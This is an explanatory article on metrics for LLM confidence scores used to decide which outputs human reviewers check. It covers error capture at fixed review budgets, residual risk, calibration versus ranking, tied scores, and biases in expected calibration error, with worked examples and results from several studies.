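# Metrics for model uncertainty when confidence decides what humans review

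## How a confidence score decides what a human checks

Confidence-based review is used when an AI system produces more outputs than people can read. Each output gets a score for how likely it is to be correct. People read the outputs with the lowest scores, and the others go out unread. Researchers study this arrangement as selective prediction, where a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest, or as learning to defer, where a person takes over the inputs on which the model abstains. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the theory to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it.

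Social media companies faced a shortage of human reviewers early. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Large language models (LLMs) have since created the same shortage in office work, where they answer questions about documents, tables and policies. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often cannot check every answer before a user sees it.

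If the confidence score is poor, reviewers spend their time checking correct answers while wrong ones are released without review. Several metrics exist for judging confidence scores, and which score is best can depend on the metric.

### From answer to release

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, break the process into five steps: solve, score, select, intervene, release.

The model first answers the questions, and the fraction of its answers that are wrong is called the error prevalence. This fraction varies a lot with the model and the task. Gulati and Wunder tested three small open models on two sets of mathematics problems and found error prevalences from 6.1% to 49.4%. A company that has just received a batch of answers does not know which ones are wrong, and often has only a rough idea of how many.

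Next, each answer gets a numerical score that rises with confidence that the answer is correct. (Some papers use a risk or uncertainty score, which runs the other way and can be converted by reversing its sign.) An LLM builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token. But Alves and Vermeersch (2026) note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct. So engineers improvise a score by averaging the token probabilities, asking the model how confident it is, or having a model judge the answer in a separate call. If they have access to the model's activations, they can also train a small classifier on them to predict whether the answer is correct.

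The lowest-scoring outputs then go to human reviewers, up to the review budget, which is the fraction of outputs that people can check. In *PairAudit* (2026), reviewers start with the least confident prediction and stop when they reach capacity. When several answers share the score at the cutoff, Gulati and Wunder pick among them at random.

Tie-breaking matters because LLMs use very few numbers when asked for their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42% of the questions. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested used only 8 distinct values to rate 10,705 of its own answers. Older models also repeated the same few values, and the problem has only partly gone away in newer ones. *Llamas Know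 What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) reported that GPT-4 gave 0.9 on half of all examples. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers at 90 or above, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers somewhat more. When the cutoff falls on a value that many answers share, chance decides which of those answers a person reads.

In the fourth step, people check what the score has selected. Error capture is the fraction of all errors that fall inside the review budget. Gulati and Wunder call it error recall, and Park and colleagues report its complement, the fraction of wrong answers that nobody reviewed. Analysts usually assume that a reviewer who sees an error corrects it. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* that this is a simplification.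 The assumption is convenient because it separates the quality of the score from the quality of the reviewers.

Finally, the system sends the remaining answers to users without review, including any wrong answers with high scores. The error rate among these released answers is the residual risk.

The method of selecting outputs for review can change the workload considerably. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked an LLM's judgements about patients' courses of treatment. To reduce the residual error to 5%, they had to review 81.9% of the cohort in random order, 62.2% when starting with the patients on whom the LLM reported the least confidence, and 44.6% when using the researchers' own selection method.

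Some errors are more serious than others. The people running the system decide which errors count as serious for their work, and serious-error capture is the fraction of those that fall inside the review budget. It can differ from error capture. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of LLMs to sort errors in Pali-to-English translation into major and minor. It estimated that reviewing the riskiest 20% of the corpus would catch 40.0% of the major errors and 30.5% of all errors. Serious errors can also be harder to catch than other errors. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on medical triage, where the dangerous mistake is to rate a patient as much less urgent than they are. For most models with enough severe cases to compare, confidence on those mistakes was about as high as on correct ratings, or higher. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable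 5 were exceptions, with lower confidence on the severe mistakes.

### True numbers and a useful order

A score can be good in two quite separate ways.

A confidence score may be calibrated, meaning that its values match how often the answers are correct. Of all the answers with a calibrated score of 0.6, about 60% are correct. The confidence a model states is often poorly calibrated. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers to which it gave 95. Calibration is a property of the particular score rather than the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

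The other useful property of a confidence score is ranking, which many papers call discrimination. It means that wrong answers get lower scores than correct ones, so the errors come first in the review queue.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard example, a score of 0.6 on every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because it gives a reviewer no reason to check one answer before another. Real scores can show a milder form of this problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals with almost the same average gap between confidence and accuracy, between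 0.036 and 0.043. The signal based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, where resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. These pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, so the comparison is a little loose, but it supports the same conclusion.

Ranking does not need calibration either. Halving every score would destroy any calibration the scores had but leave the queue unchanged. Gulati and Wunder make the general point that any strictly increasing transformation of a score selects the same answers when the number of reviews is fixed. The usual repairs for calibration therefore do not improve such a queue. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides a model's raw output by a constant chosen to fit past data, then converts the result into a probability. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box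 LLM Classification* (2026) points out that this can move where a threshold falls but can never change the ranking. Poorly calibrated scores have also proved useful in practice. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, confidence differed visibly from accuracy on several datasets, yet withholding a moderate share of the least confident predictions often improved the accuracy of the rest.

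### Fifty answers, or everything below 0.7

Which of the two virtues matters more depends on how the organisation decides when to stop reviewing.

Under a fixed-capacity rule, people review a set number of answers, such as the 50 with the lowest confidence scores. The workload is known in advance, but the cutoff score varies. Under a threshold rule, people review every answer that scores below a fixed value, such as 0.7, so the workload varies and may exceed what reviewers can handle. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector of AI-written peer reviews, illustrates the threshold rule. With a threshold of 0.80, it handles 79% of peer reviews automatically, at 94.7% accuracy, and the other 21% go to people.

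A threshold rule uses confidence scores as they are, so poor calibration directly harms its results. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a threshold of 0.9 on 18 labelling tasks. On the worst task, which concerned empathy, 78% of items met the threshold, but only 38% of those were labelled correctly, barely above the 37% accuracy across the whole task.

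There is still a good argument for thresholds when every review has a cost, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for setting them. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the output is still wrong after review. Releasing the output costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is worthwhile exactly when q < 1 − r − c/L. If an error costs four times as much as a review and reviewers leave 5% of outputs wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.70. If an error costs twenty times as much, the threshold rises to 0.90. The rule requires q to be a real probability and implicitly assumes that one can always buy another review.

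Often nobody can put a precise cost on deferring an input to a reviewer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes this case, where the limit is how fast reviewers can work through the deferred inputs. Lykouris and Weng describe the effect of static thresholds in content moderation, where the number of borderline posts and the number of reviewers at work both vary. In some periods posts wait in a backlog, while in others reviewers have time to spare and errors just outside the borderline band go uncorrected.

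In theory, setting a threshold and setting a review budget are closely related. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) analysed three versions of the problem: a fixed penalty per rejected input, a maximum error rate among accepted inputs, and a minimum share of inputs to accept. The solution to all three has the same form: rank inputs by expected loss, reject those above a cutoff, and if necessary choose at random among those exactly at the cutoff. A budget can also be converted into thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) search for the thresholds that give the most correct decisions while keeping the expected number of reviews within the budget. These thresholds depend on the distribution of scores, so they need to be recalculated when it shifts.

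### An example with three scores

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 answers. Of these, 100 are wrong (an error prevalence of 10%), and 10 of those errors are serious. Staff can check 50 answers (a review budget of 5%), and they correct every error they see. The figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic for an audit. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and LLMs share, estimates that if about 1% of cases involve serious harm, an auditor must judge about 1,000 cases to expect ten such cases.

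Of the three available scores, A and B each divide the answers into four blocks, from least to most confident. The order within each block is random.

| Block | Answers | A: confidence | A: errors | A: serious errors | B: confidence | B: errors | B: serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 50 | 0.20 | 40 | 1 | 0.60 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.867 | 20 | 1 | 0.667 | 50 | 3 |
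| 3 | 300 | 0.933 | 20 | 3 | 0.917 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 (most confident) | 500 | 0.96 | 20 | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 10 | | 100 | 10 |

Score C is 0.90 for every answer.

The answers and errors are the same for all three scores, but the blocks differ, so the 50 answers in A's first block may be quite different from the 50 in B's. The confidence in each row is the fraction of the block's answers that are correct. In A's first block, for example, 10 of the 50 answers are correct, so the confidence is 0.20. Score C's confidence of 0.90 also matches its accuracy, since 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct. All three scores are therefore perfectly calibrated on these answers.

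Under a threshold rule with a cutoff of 0.7, score A sends 50 answers to review, which is exactly what the staff can manage. Score B sends 200, four times their capacity, and score C sends none. Under the fixed-capacity rule, the staff read 50 answers whichever score is used. With A or B, these are the first block, and with C they are a random sample of all the answers.

The first row of the table already shows a trade-off, because A's block has more errors and B's has more serious ones. But a manager would seldom see such a table, since somebody would have to check all 1,000 answers to fill it in. Vendors and researchers usually publish only a summary figure or two for each score, such as a calibration error or the area under a curve. Which published figure should the manager use to choose between the scores?

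## Counting the errors caught at a fixed review budget

The manager can compare scores directly on a sample in which somebody has already checked every answer. The manager uses each score in turn to fill the review queue, counts the errors in the queue, and prefers the score with the higher count. Published results rarely give the count itself. They usually divide it by another quantity, which differs between papers.

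### One count, three ratios

Suppose a system produces N outputs, W of them wrong, and people review M of the outputs and find C errors. Error capture is C/W, the fraction of all errors that reviewers found. Precision among reviewed items is C/M, the fraction of reviews in which people found an error. Residual risk is (W − C)/(N − M), the number of errors nobody found divided by the number of outputs released without review.

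Residual risk follows from capture by counting. Of the W errors, a fraction (1 − capture) goes out unreviewed. Of the N outputs, a fraction (1 − b) goes out unreviewed, where b = M/N is the review budget. Since W/N is the error prevalence,

residual risk = prevalence × (1 − capture) / (1 − b).

Gulati and Wunder prove this identity and point out that, for a given prevalence and budget, capture and residual risk determine each other. A vendor who reports high capture and low residual risk on the same test has therefore reported one result twice. Precision adds nothing new either, because it equals capture × prevalence / b. However, reviewers can calculate precision from their own records, while capture and residual risk also require the number of errors among outputs that nobody read.

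### Between chance and the ceiling

A capture figure is easier to interpret when compared with random and perfect rankings. If people review outputs in random order, a budget of b catches on average a fraction b of the errors, and the residual risk stays equal to the prevalence. A perfect ranking puts every error ahead of every correct output, so every review finds an error until none are left, and capture reaches its maximum of min(1, b / prevalence).

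The example from the previous section has 1,000 answers and 100 errors, so the number of errors caught equals the capture in percent.

| Score | Errors caught in 50 reviews | Residual risk | Errors caught in 200 reviews | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (random order, expected) | 5 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| B | 20 | 8.4% | 70 | 3.8% |
| A | 40 | 6.3% | 60 | 5% |
| Perfect ranking | 50 | 5.3% | 100 | 0% |

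At the staff's actual budget of 50 reviews, score A has a capture of 40%, so 60 errors still reach users. Since 50 reviews can find at most 50 errors, A achieves 80% of the highest possible capture. A better score could catch at most 10 more errors at this budget, and catching the other 50 would require more reviews.

The ceiling matters even more when comparing results from different tasks. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores on each of their three models. One was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other came from a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. The table gives their results at a 5% budget, with the ceiling that follows from each prevalence.

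| Model and problems | Error prevalence | Ceiling | Capture with the probe | Capture with self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 48.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 10.1% | 8.0% |

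The probe's capture was highest on Gemma's GSM8K answers and lowest on Llama's MATH answers, but the order reverses when capture is compared with the ceiling. Llama got about half of the MATH problems wrong, and practically every answer the probe queued was an error, so no other ranking could have done noticeably better. Gemma made only 80 errors on GSM8K, and the 66 reviews in the budget caught 39 of them. The other 27 reviews went to correct answers.

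Released answers can still be unsafe when capture is close to the ceiling, as about 47% of Llama's unreviewed MATH answers were wrong even with that nearly perfect queue. The identity also explains why a large gain in capture can reduce residual risk only modestly. On GSM8K, switching from self-judgement to the probe raised capture by 22.5 percentage points for Gemma and 10.7 for Llama, but residual risk fell by only 1.4 points for Gemma and 2.0 for Llama. Llama's risk fell more, despite its smaller gain in capture, because it made about three times as many errors to begin with. Residual risk is therefore the better measure of what users receive, though capture better measures how well a score fills the queue.

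### The best score can change with the budget

If the staff in the example could check 200 answers, they would catch 60 errors with score A and 70 with score B. The order reverses because A places many errors in the first 50 positions but few in the next 150, where B places most of its errors. With 150 reviews, the staff would catch about 53 errors using either score. If all errors matter equally, the manager should prefer A for budgets below 15% and B for budgets above it.

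Gulati and Wunder found a milder version of this in real data. At a 5% budget, the probe caught more errors than self-judgement in all six comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero every time. At 10%, it had such a lead in only four. At 20%, it no longer had a clear advantage on GSM8K for Gemma or Qwen. A capture figure is therefore of little use without its budget, and a test at 20% is weak evidence of how well a method would work for a team that can check 5%. Summaries of the whole ranking can hide such changes. The popular error-detection AUROC, for example, in effect averages capture over all budgets.

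Comparisons also need to give each score the same number of reviews. In an earlier version of their analysis, Gulati and Wunder used thresholds that gave the two scores equal precision on the training data. The precisions may not stay equal on new data, so the capture figures came from different operating points. Gulati and Wunder later replaced the thresholds with a common budget.

### An early version for content moderation

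Kivlichan and colleagues, at Google Research and its sister unit Jigsaw, set out most of these measures in 2021 for the moderation of online comments. They call precision among reviewed items "review efficiency" and error capture "review effectiveness". To judge the whole system, they first define oracle-model collaborative accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions when a reviewer who is always right (the oracle) corrects the comments in the queue. Each error that the reviewer finds adds one correct decision, so

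collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + b × review efficiency.

In the example, this gives 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.94 with score A and 0.92 with score B. The difference looks small because both figures include the 900 answers that were right before review. Collaborative accuracy is better suited to comparing whole systems. A different model that was right 96% of the time would reach 0.962 even if people reviewed its answers in random order, and would leave fewer errors than the original model with score A. In experiments by Kivlichan and colleagues, one method sometimes had the best review efficiency but never the best overall system, because its predictions were weaker.

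Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a model that labels every comment harmless is 97.5% accurate. The researchers therefore prefer a version based on AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. For the collaborative version, they vary the threshold for labeling a comment toxic, let the oracle correct the same reviewed comments at every threshold, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

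They trained and tested their models on 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then applied them to about a million comments from some 50 news sites. The news comments were meant to imitate deployment, where topics and language differ from the training data. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic. Review budgets ranged from 0.1% to 20% of comments.

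The main comparison was between two strategies for choosing which comments moderators review first. The common toxicity-based strategy starts with the comments that the model rates most toxic. The uncertainty-based strategy ranks comments by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, so it starts with those whose p is closest to 0.5. The uncertainty-based strategy consistently gave the higher collaborative AUROC. On Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty improved this measure more than any change of model did, at every budget tested.

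The uncertainty-based queue's lead was less consistent on capture. On Wikipedia comments, it caught more errors than the toxicity-based queue up to a budget of about 15%, but on news comments it did so only up to about 2%. The researchers think this is because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a long enough list of apparently toxic comments contained many errors. (The captions are inconsistent about Wikipedia. One puts a brief crossover in review efficiency at 2%, but efficiency and capture must favour the same queue for the same model and budget.) Even at budgets where the toxicity-based queue caught more errors, its collaborative AUROC stayed lower. It mostly corrected false alarms and corrected fewer of the toxic comments that the model had missed.

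In theory, the uncertainty-based queue is best. Muric and Minton show that, under a fixed budget, the best policy is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. This result assumes the probabilities are accurate, so the toxicity-based queue could overtake only because the models' probabilities were inaccurate. The best range of scores to review also changes when the goal is F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed positives.

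Kivlichan and colleagues also asked whether standard calibration metrics identify the models that work best with reviewers. They compared two such metrics, the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE), with "calibration AUPRC", the area under the curve of review efficiency against capture as the budget grows. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

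All five methods in the table start from BERT, an older language model. MC dropout averages ten predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained models. SNGP changes the model so that its confidence should be lower on unfamiliar inputs.

| Method, on Wikipedia comments | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Calibration AUPRC (higher is better) |
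|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.0548 | 0.0245 | 0.4053 |
| MC dropout | 0.0508 | 0.0198 | 0.4020 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0544 | 0.0235 | 0.4045 |
| SNGP | 0.0548 | 0.0280 | 0.4063 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.0549 | 0.0281 | 0.4158 |

MC dropout had the best Brier score and ECE but the worst calibration AUPRC, and the reverse was true of the SNGP ensemble. At small budgets, ranking the methods by review efficiency gave the same order as ranking them by calibration AUPRC, so someone choosing by Brier score would have picked MC dropout, whose review queue contained the fewest errors. The researchers conclude that the Brier score tracks collaborative performance poorly because it averages over all predictions and measures their order only indirectly.

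The evidence from this table is thin because it covers only five methods and the differences are small. The same paper also has an exception among a second set of models, trained with focal loss, which concentrates training on hard examples. In that set, the SNGP ensemble had the best Brier score and the highest review efficiency but ranked third on calibration AUPRC.

The results on news comments give a stronger reason for caution. The single model was much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones there, with its AUROC for toxicity falling from 0.97 to 0.78, yet its Brier score improved from 0.055 to 0.025. This is probably because toxic comments were rarer in the news data, so a model that leans towards "harmless" does well on average.

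### The same count under other names

Later papers use the same quantities under different names. Park and colleagues call their complement of capture wrong-answer exposure. Lower is better, and the ceiling becomes a floor. With score A and 50 reviews, exposure is 0.60, and it cannot go below 0.50. (They also define a version that takes into account whether a reviewer can repair the error.)

Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, had LLMs match table cells to Wikidata entries. They plot collaborative accuracy, which is the accuracy of the whole dataset after an annotator who is always right has corrected the most uncertain fraction. They also plot curves for random selection and for an oracle that knows the true answers, and the gap to the oracle shows how much room for improvement remains. The gain over random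 selection was largest at small review budgets.

A random-review baseline is just as useful when a paper leaves it out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on financial question answering, reports how many confident errors reviewers would catch at a 20% budget. Scores based on the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of them, and probes of its internal state caught 26% to 40%. Random review would catch 20%, so some of the output-based scores did worse than chance. This counts less against those scores because the model made these errors with high confidence, and a confidence score will tend to put such errors late in the queue almost by definition.

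Other names are easier to misread. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) concerns models that label every pixel of an image and can defer some pixels to a person. It reports an "error reduction" of 79.5% when the model defers 25% of the pixels. A phrase like this could mean either capture or the fall in the error rate among unreviewed outputs. In the example, score A has a capture of 40% at 50 reviews, but the error rate among unreviewed answers falls by 37%, from 10% to 6.3%.

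The gap is much wider for one simple policy in the segmentation paper, which deferred 33.4% of pixels and reduced error by 26.5%. If 26.5% is the share of all errors that were in the deferred pixels, the policy did worse than deferring pixels at random. If it is the relative fall in the error rate among the remaining pixels, the policy caught about 51% of the errors, well above chance.

### Tied scores and yes/no flags

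A fixed budget often runs out in the middle of a group of outputs with the same score. If an analyst simply takes them in the order of the file, the measured capture depends on how somebody happened to sort it. Gulati and Wunder instead calculate the average over all random choices within the tied group:

expected errors caught = errors below the cutoff score + places left × (errors in the tied group / size of the tied group).

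With score A and 100 reviews, for instance, the staff catch the 40 errors in the first block and use the remaining 50 reviews on a block of 150 answers with 20 errors. The expected total is 40 + 50 × 20/150, or about 46.7 errors caught.

How much ties matter depends on where the score comes from. Ties can be severe when a model states its confidence as a round number, as the previous section described. The "yes" probability that Gulati and Wunder used was much finer-grained. For Gemma on GSM8K, the 1,319 scores took 144 distinct values, even though 1,270 of the scores lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The largest tied group had 64 answers, but no more than two answers were tied at the 5% cutoff in any of their six tests.

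Scores based on repeated sampling can have very large tied groups. Bono and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. Gemma 2 9B gave a correct answer all ten times on 67% of the questions and the same wrong answer all ten times on another 10%. All of these questions have an uncertainty of zero. After reviewing the other 23%, the annotator is left with a tied group in which about 13% of the answers are wrong, and the score can't help find them.

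A yes/no flag is the extreme case because it has only two possible scores. Reviewers draw at random from the flagged outputs, so capture rises in a straight line as the budget grows. After reviewing all the flagged outputs, they draw at random from the rest, and capture rises along a second line, which is flatter if errors are more common among the flagged outputs.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such a flag in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using a dataset of comparisons between AI systems. People had judged which system was better on each of four criteria and had also named an overall winner or declared a tie. A simple rule picked the system that had won more criteria, which produced 26,710 verdicts. The flag marked the 2,222 verdicts (8.3%) where the winner had taken two criteria, lost one and tied one, a lead that a modest change in the criteria's weights could erase.

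The researchers compared the flag with two other ways of filling the queue. One started with the verdicts that had the smallest margin of victory. The other used a logistic regression, fitted to earlier verdicts, to predict errors. They also counted errors in two ways. The narrower count included only directional errors, where the rule picked one system and the person preferred the other. There were 487 of these. The broader count added verdicts where the person declared a tie, for a total of 2,035.

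| Errors counted | Queue | 1% budget | 5% | 8.3% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional only | Flag | 6.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 54.9% | 59.9% |
| Directional only | Smallest margin | 3.2% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 64.1% |
| Directional only | Fitted model | 13.1% | 42.9% | 53.8% | 59.8% | 76.3% |
| Ties included | Flag | 2.9% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Ties included | Smallest margin | 2.8% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 27.9% | 55.7% |
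| Ties included | Fitted model | 3.8% | 20.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% | 61.3% |

Each 1% of verdicts reviewed from the flagged set catches another 6.5% of the directional errors, until the flagged set runs out at 8.3%. After that, each further 1% adds only about half a percentage point. At a budget of 8.3%, the flag catches as many errors as the fitted model. At 1%, it catches half as many, because the model also ranks verdicts within the flagged set and the flag cannot. A vendor who tested both only at 8.3% would conclude that they were equally good.

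### What counts as an error

The share of errors caught in the table also depends heavily on how an error is defined. With a 5% budget and the same flag, reviewers catch 32.5% of directional errors, but only 14.3% of errors when ties count too. The queue contains the same 1,335 verdicts in both cases. An average of about 158 are directional errors, and about 290 are errors under the broader definition. The share falls because the broader definition increases the total number of errors much more than the number caught.

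Part of the drop occurs because 1,335 reviews could in principle catch all 487 directional errors but at most 66% of the 2,035 errors in the broader count. The rest occurs because the flag is better at finding verdicts where the person preferred the other system than verdicts where the person saw no winner. It catches 6.5 times as many directional errors as random review would, and 2.9 times as many errors in the broader count.

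The definition of an error can change which queue is better. At a 5% budget, the flag catches twice as many directional errors as the smallest-margin queue, but the two catch almost the same number of errors if naming a winner where people saw a tie also counts. At 10%, the flag still catches many more directional errors but fewer errors on the broader count. Before comparing scores, an organisation therefore has to decide whether mistakes on ties are worth a reviewer's time.

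## Expected calibration error and the flaws in its estimate

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common published measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, so it may well be the first figure the manager sees. Computing it requires a sample of answers that somebody has already checked. An analyst then takes three steps:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 1.
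2. In each bin, find the mean confidence and the accuracy (the fraction of answers that are correct), and take the absolute difference between them.
3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of answers in it.

If n_b of the N answers fall in bin b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b)|.

All three scores in the running example have an ECE of zero. To get a positive value, suppose score A gave its first block a confidence of 0.30 instead of 0.20, and its last block 0.99 instead of 0.96. Three of the ten equal-width bins then contain answers.

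| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 50 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 150 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.020, so confidence and accuracy differ by two percentage points on average. The review queue stays the same because the blocks are still in the same order.

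The number of bins is a convention. Fifteen equal-width bins were the most popular choice when Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, uses ten bins and warns that the results are sensitive to this choice.

### The true error and its estimate

The published figure estimates the true calibration error, which nobody can observe directly. The true error is the gap between each confidence value and the long-run accuracy of answers with that value, averaged over all the answers the system might produce. If Z is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it equals E[|E[Y | Z] − Z|]. A sample may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.9137, which is too few to estimate the accuracy at that value well. Binning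 addresses this by pooling answers with similar confidence. Roelofs and colleagues point out that the binned figure is not an expectation, and prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated".

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) separates the two main causes of error in the estimate. Random variation in a finite sample raises the estimate, while opposite errors that cancel within a bin lower it.

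Random variation pushes the ECE estimate above zero even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a confidence of about 0.90 and a 90% chance of being correct, and are divided into ten bins of 100. A bin will contain 90 correct answers on average, but 87 or 93 would be quite normal. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, or 0.024. Because ECE uses absolute values, a bin that is too high can't offset one that is too low, so the estimate averages about 0.024 when the true error is zero. Halving this noise takes four times as many checked answers.

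The noise can even make a useless score look best calibrated. Suppose the manager tests scores A, B and C on a new batch of 1,000 answers, with the same block sizes and the same chance of an error in each block. With ten equal-width bins, ECE would average about 0.010 for A and B but 0.008 for C. Score C would tend to have the lowest ECE because all its answers share one large bin, even though it gives reviewers no help.

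A model also looks less well calibrated on a small sample than on a large one. In the ten-bin example, using 100 answers instead of 1,000 would raise the average estimate from 0.024 to about 0.07. A manager comparing a large department with a small one could conclude that the model was less well calibrated for the small one when there was no difference. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns of this effect in comparisons between subgroups. The effect applies to both smoothed and binned measures.

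Roelofs and colleagues also simulated how much data it takes to detect real miscalibration. They needed more than 10,000 examples to reliably detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures are only a rough guide to other cases, because the simulation used scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a version of ECE that squares the gaps. But they suggest that a vendor's claim to have reduced ECE from 0.03 to 0.02 means very little if it was measured on a few hundred answers.

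### Cancellation and the choice of bins

Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.89, and 80% of these are correct. It gives the other half 0.91, and all of these are correct. Each confidence is off by 0.09, so the true calibration error is 0.09. With 15 equal-width bins, both values fall in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933. The mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.90 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.09.

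A second model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0.05 with either ten or 15 bins. An analyst will therefore prefer the first model when using 15 bins but the second when using ten.

If the first model had assigned every answer a confidence of exactly 0.90, its score would have been perfectly calibrated, like score C, and no choice of bins would have revealed a problem.

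Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each, which increases the noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size, and also depends on the distribution of scores and on the unknown calibration curve. Adding bins as data arrive doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that if the number of observations per bin stays bounded as the bins get narrower, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model never falls below a "noise floor". They also worry that analysts can fudge their results, on purpose or by accident, through their choice of bins, which is a particular problem for regulators who want one standard.

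The placement of the bins matters too. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that neural networks are usually very confident, so one or two equal-width bins typically determine most of the ECE. The same can happen with recent LLMs. In one test mentioned earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or above. With ten equal-width bins, nearly all of them would fall in the top bin, and ECE would be little more than the difference between the model's average confidence and its overall accuracy.

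The usual alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Nixon and colleagues found that these bins gave more stable rankings of calibration methods when the number of bins changed, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates. Equal-mass bins are harder to use when LLMs state their confidence in words, because more answers can share a single value, such as 95, than a bin is supposed to hold.

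### What the average leaves out

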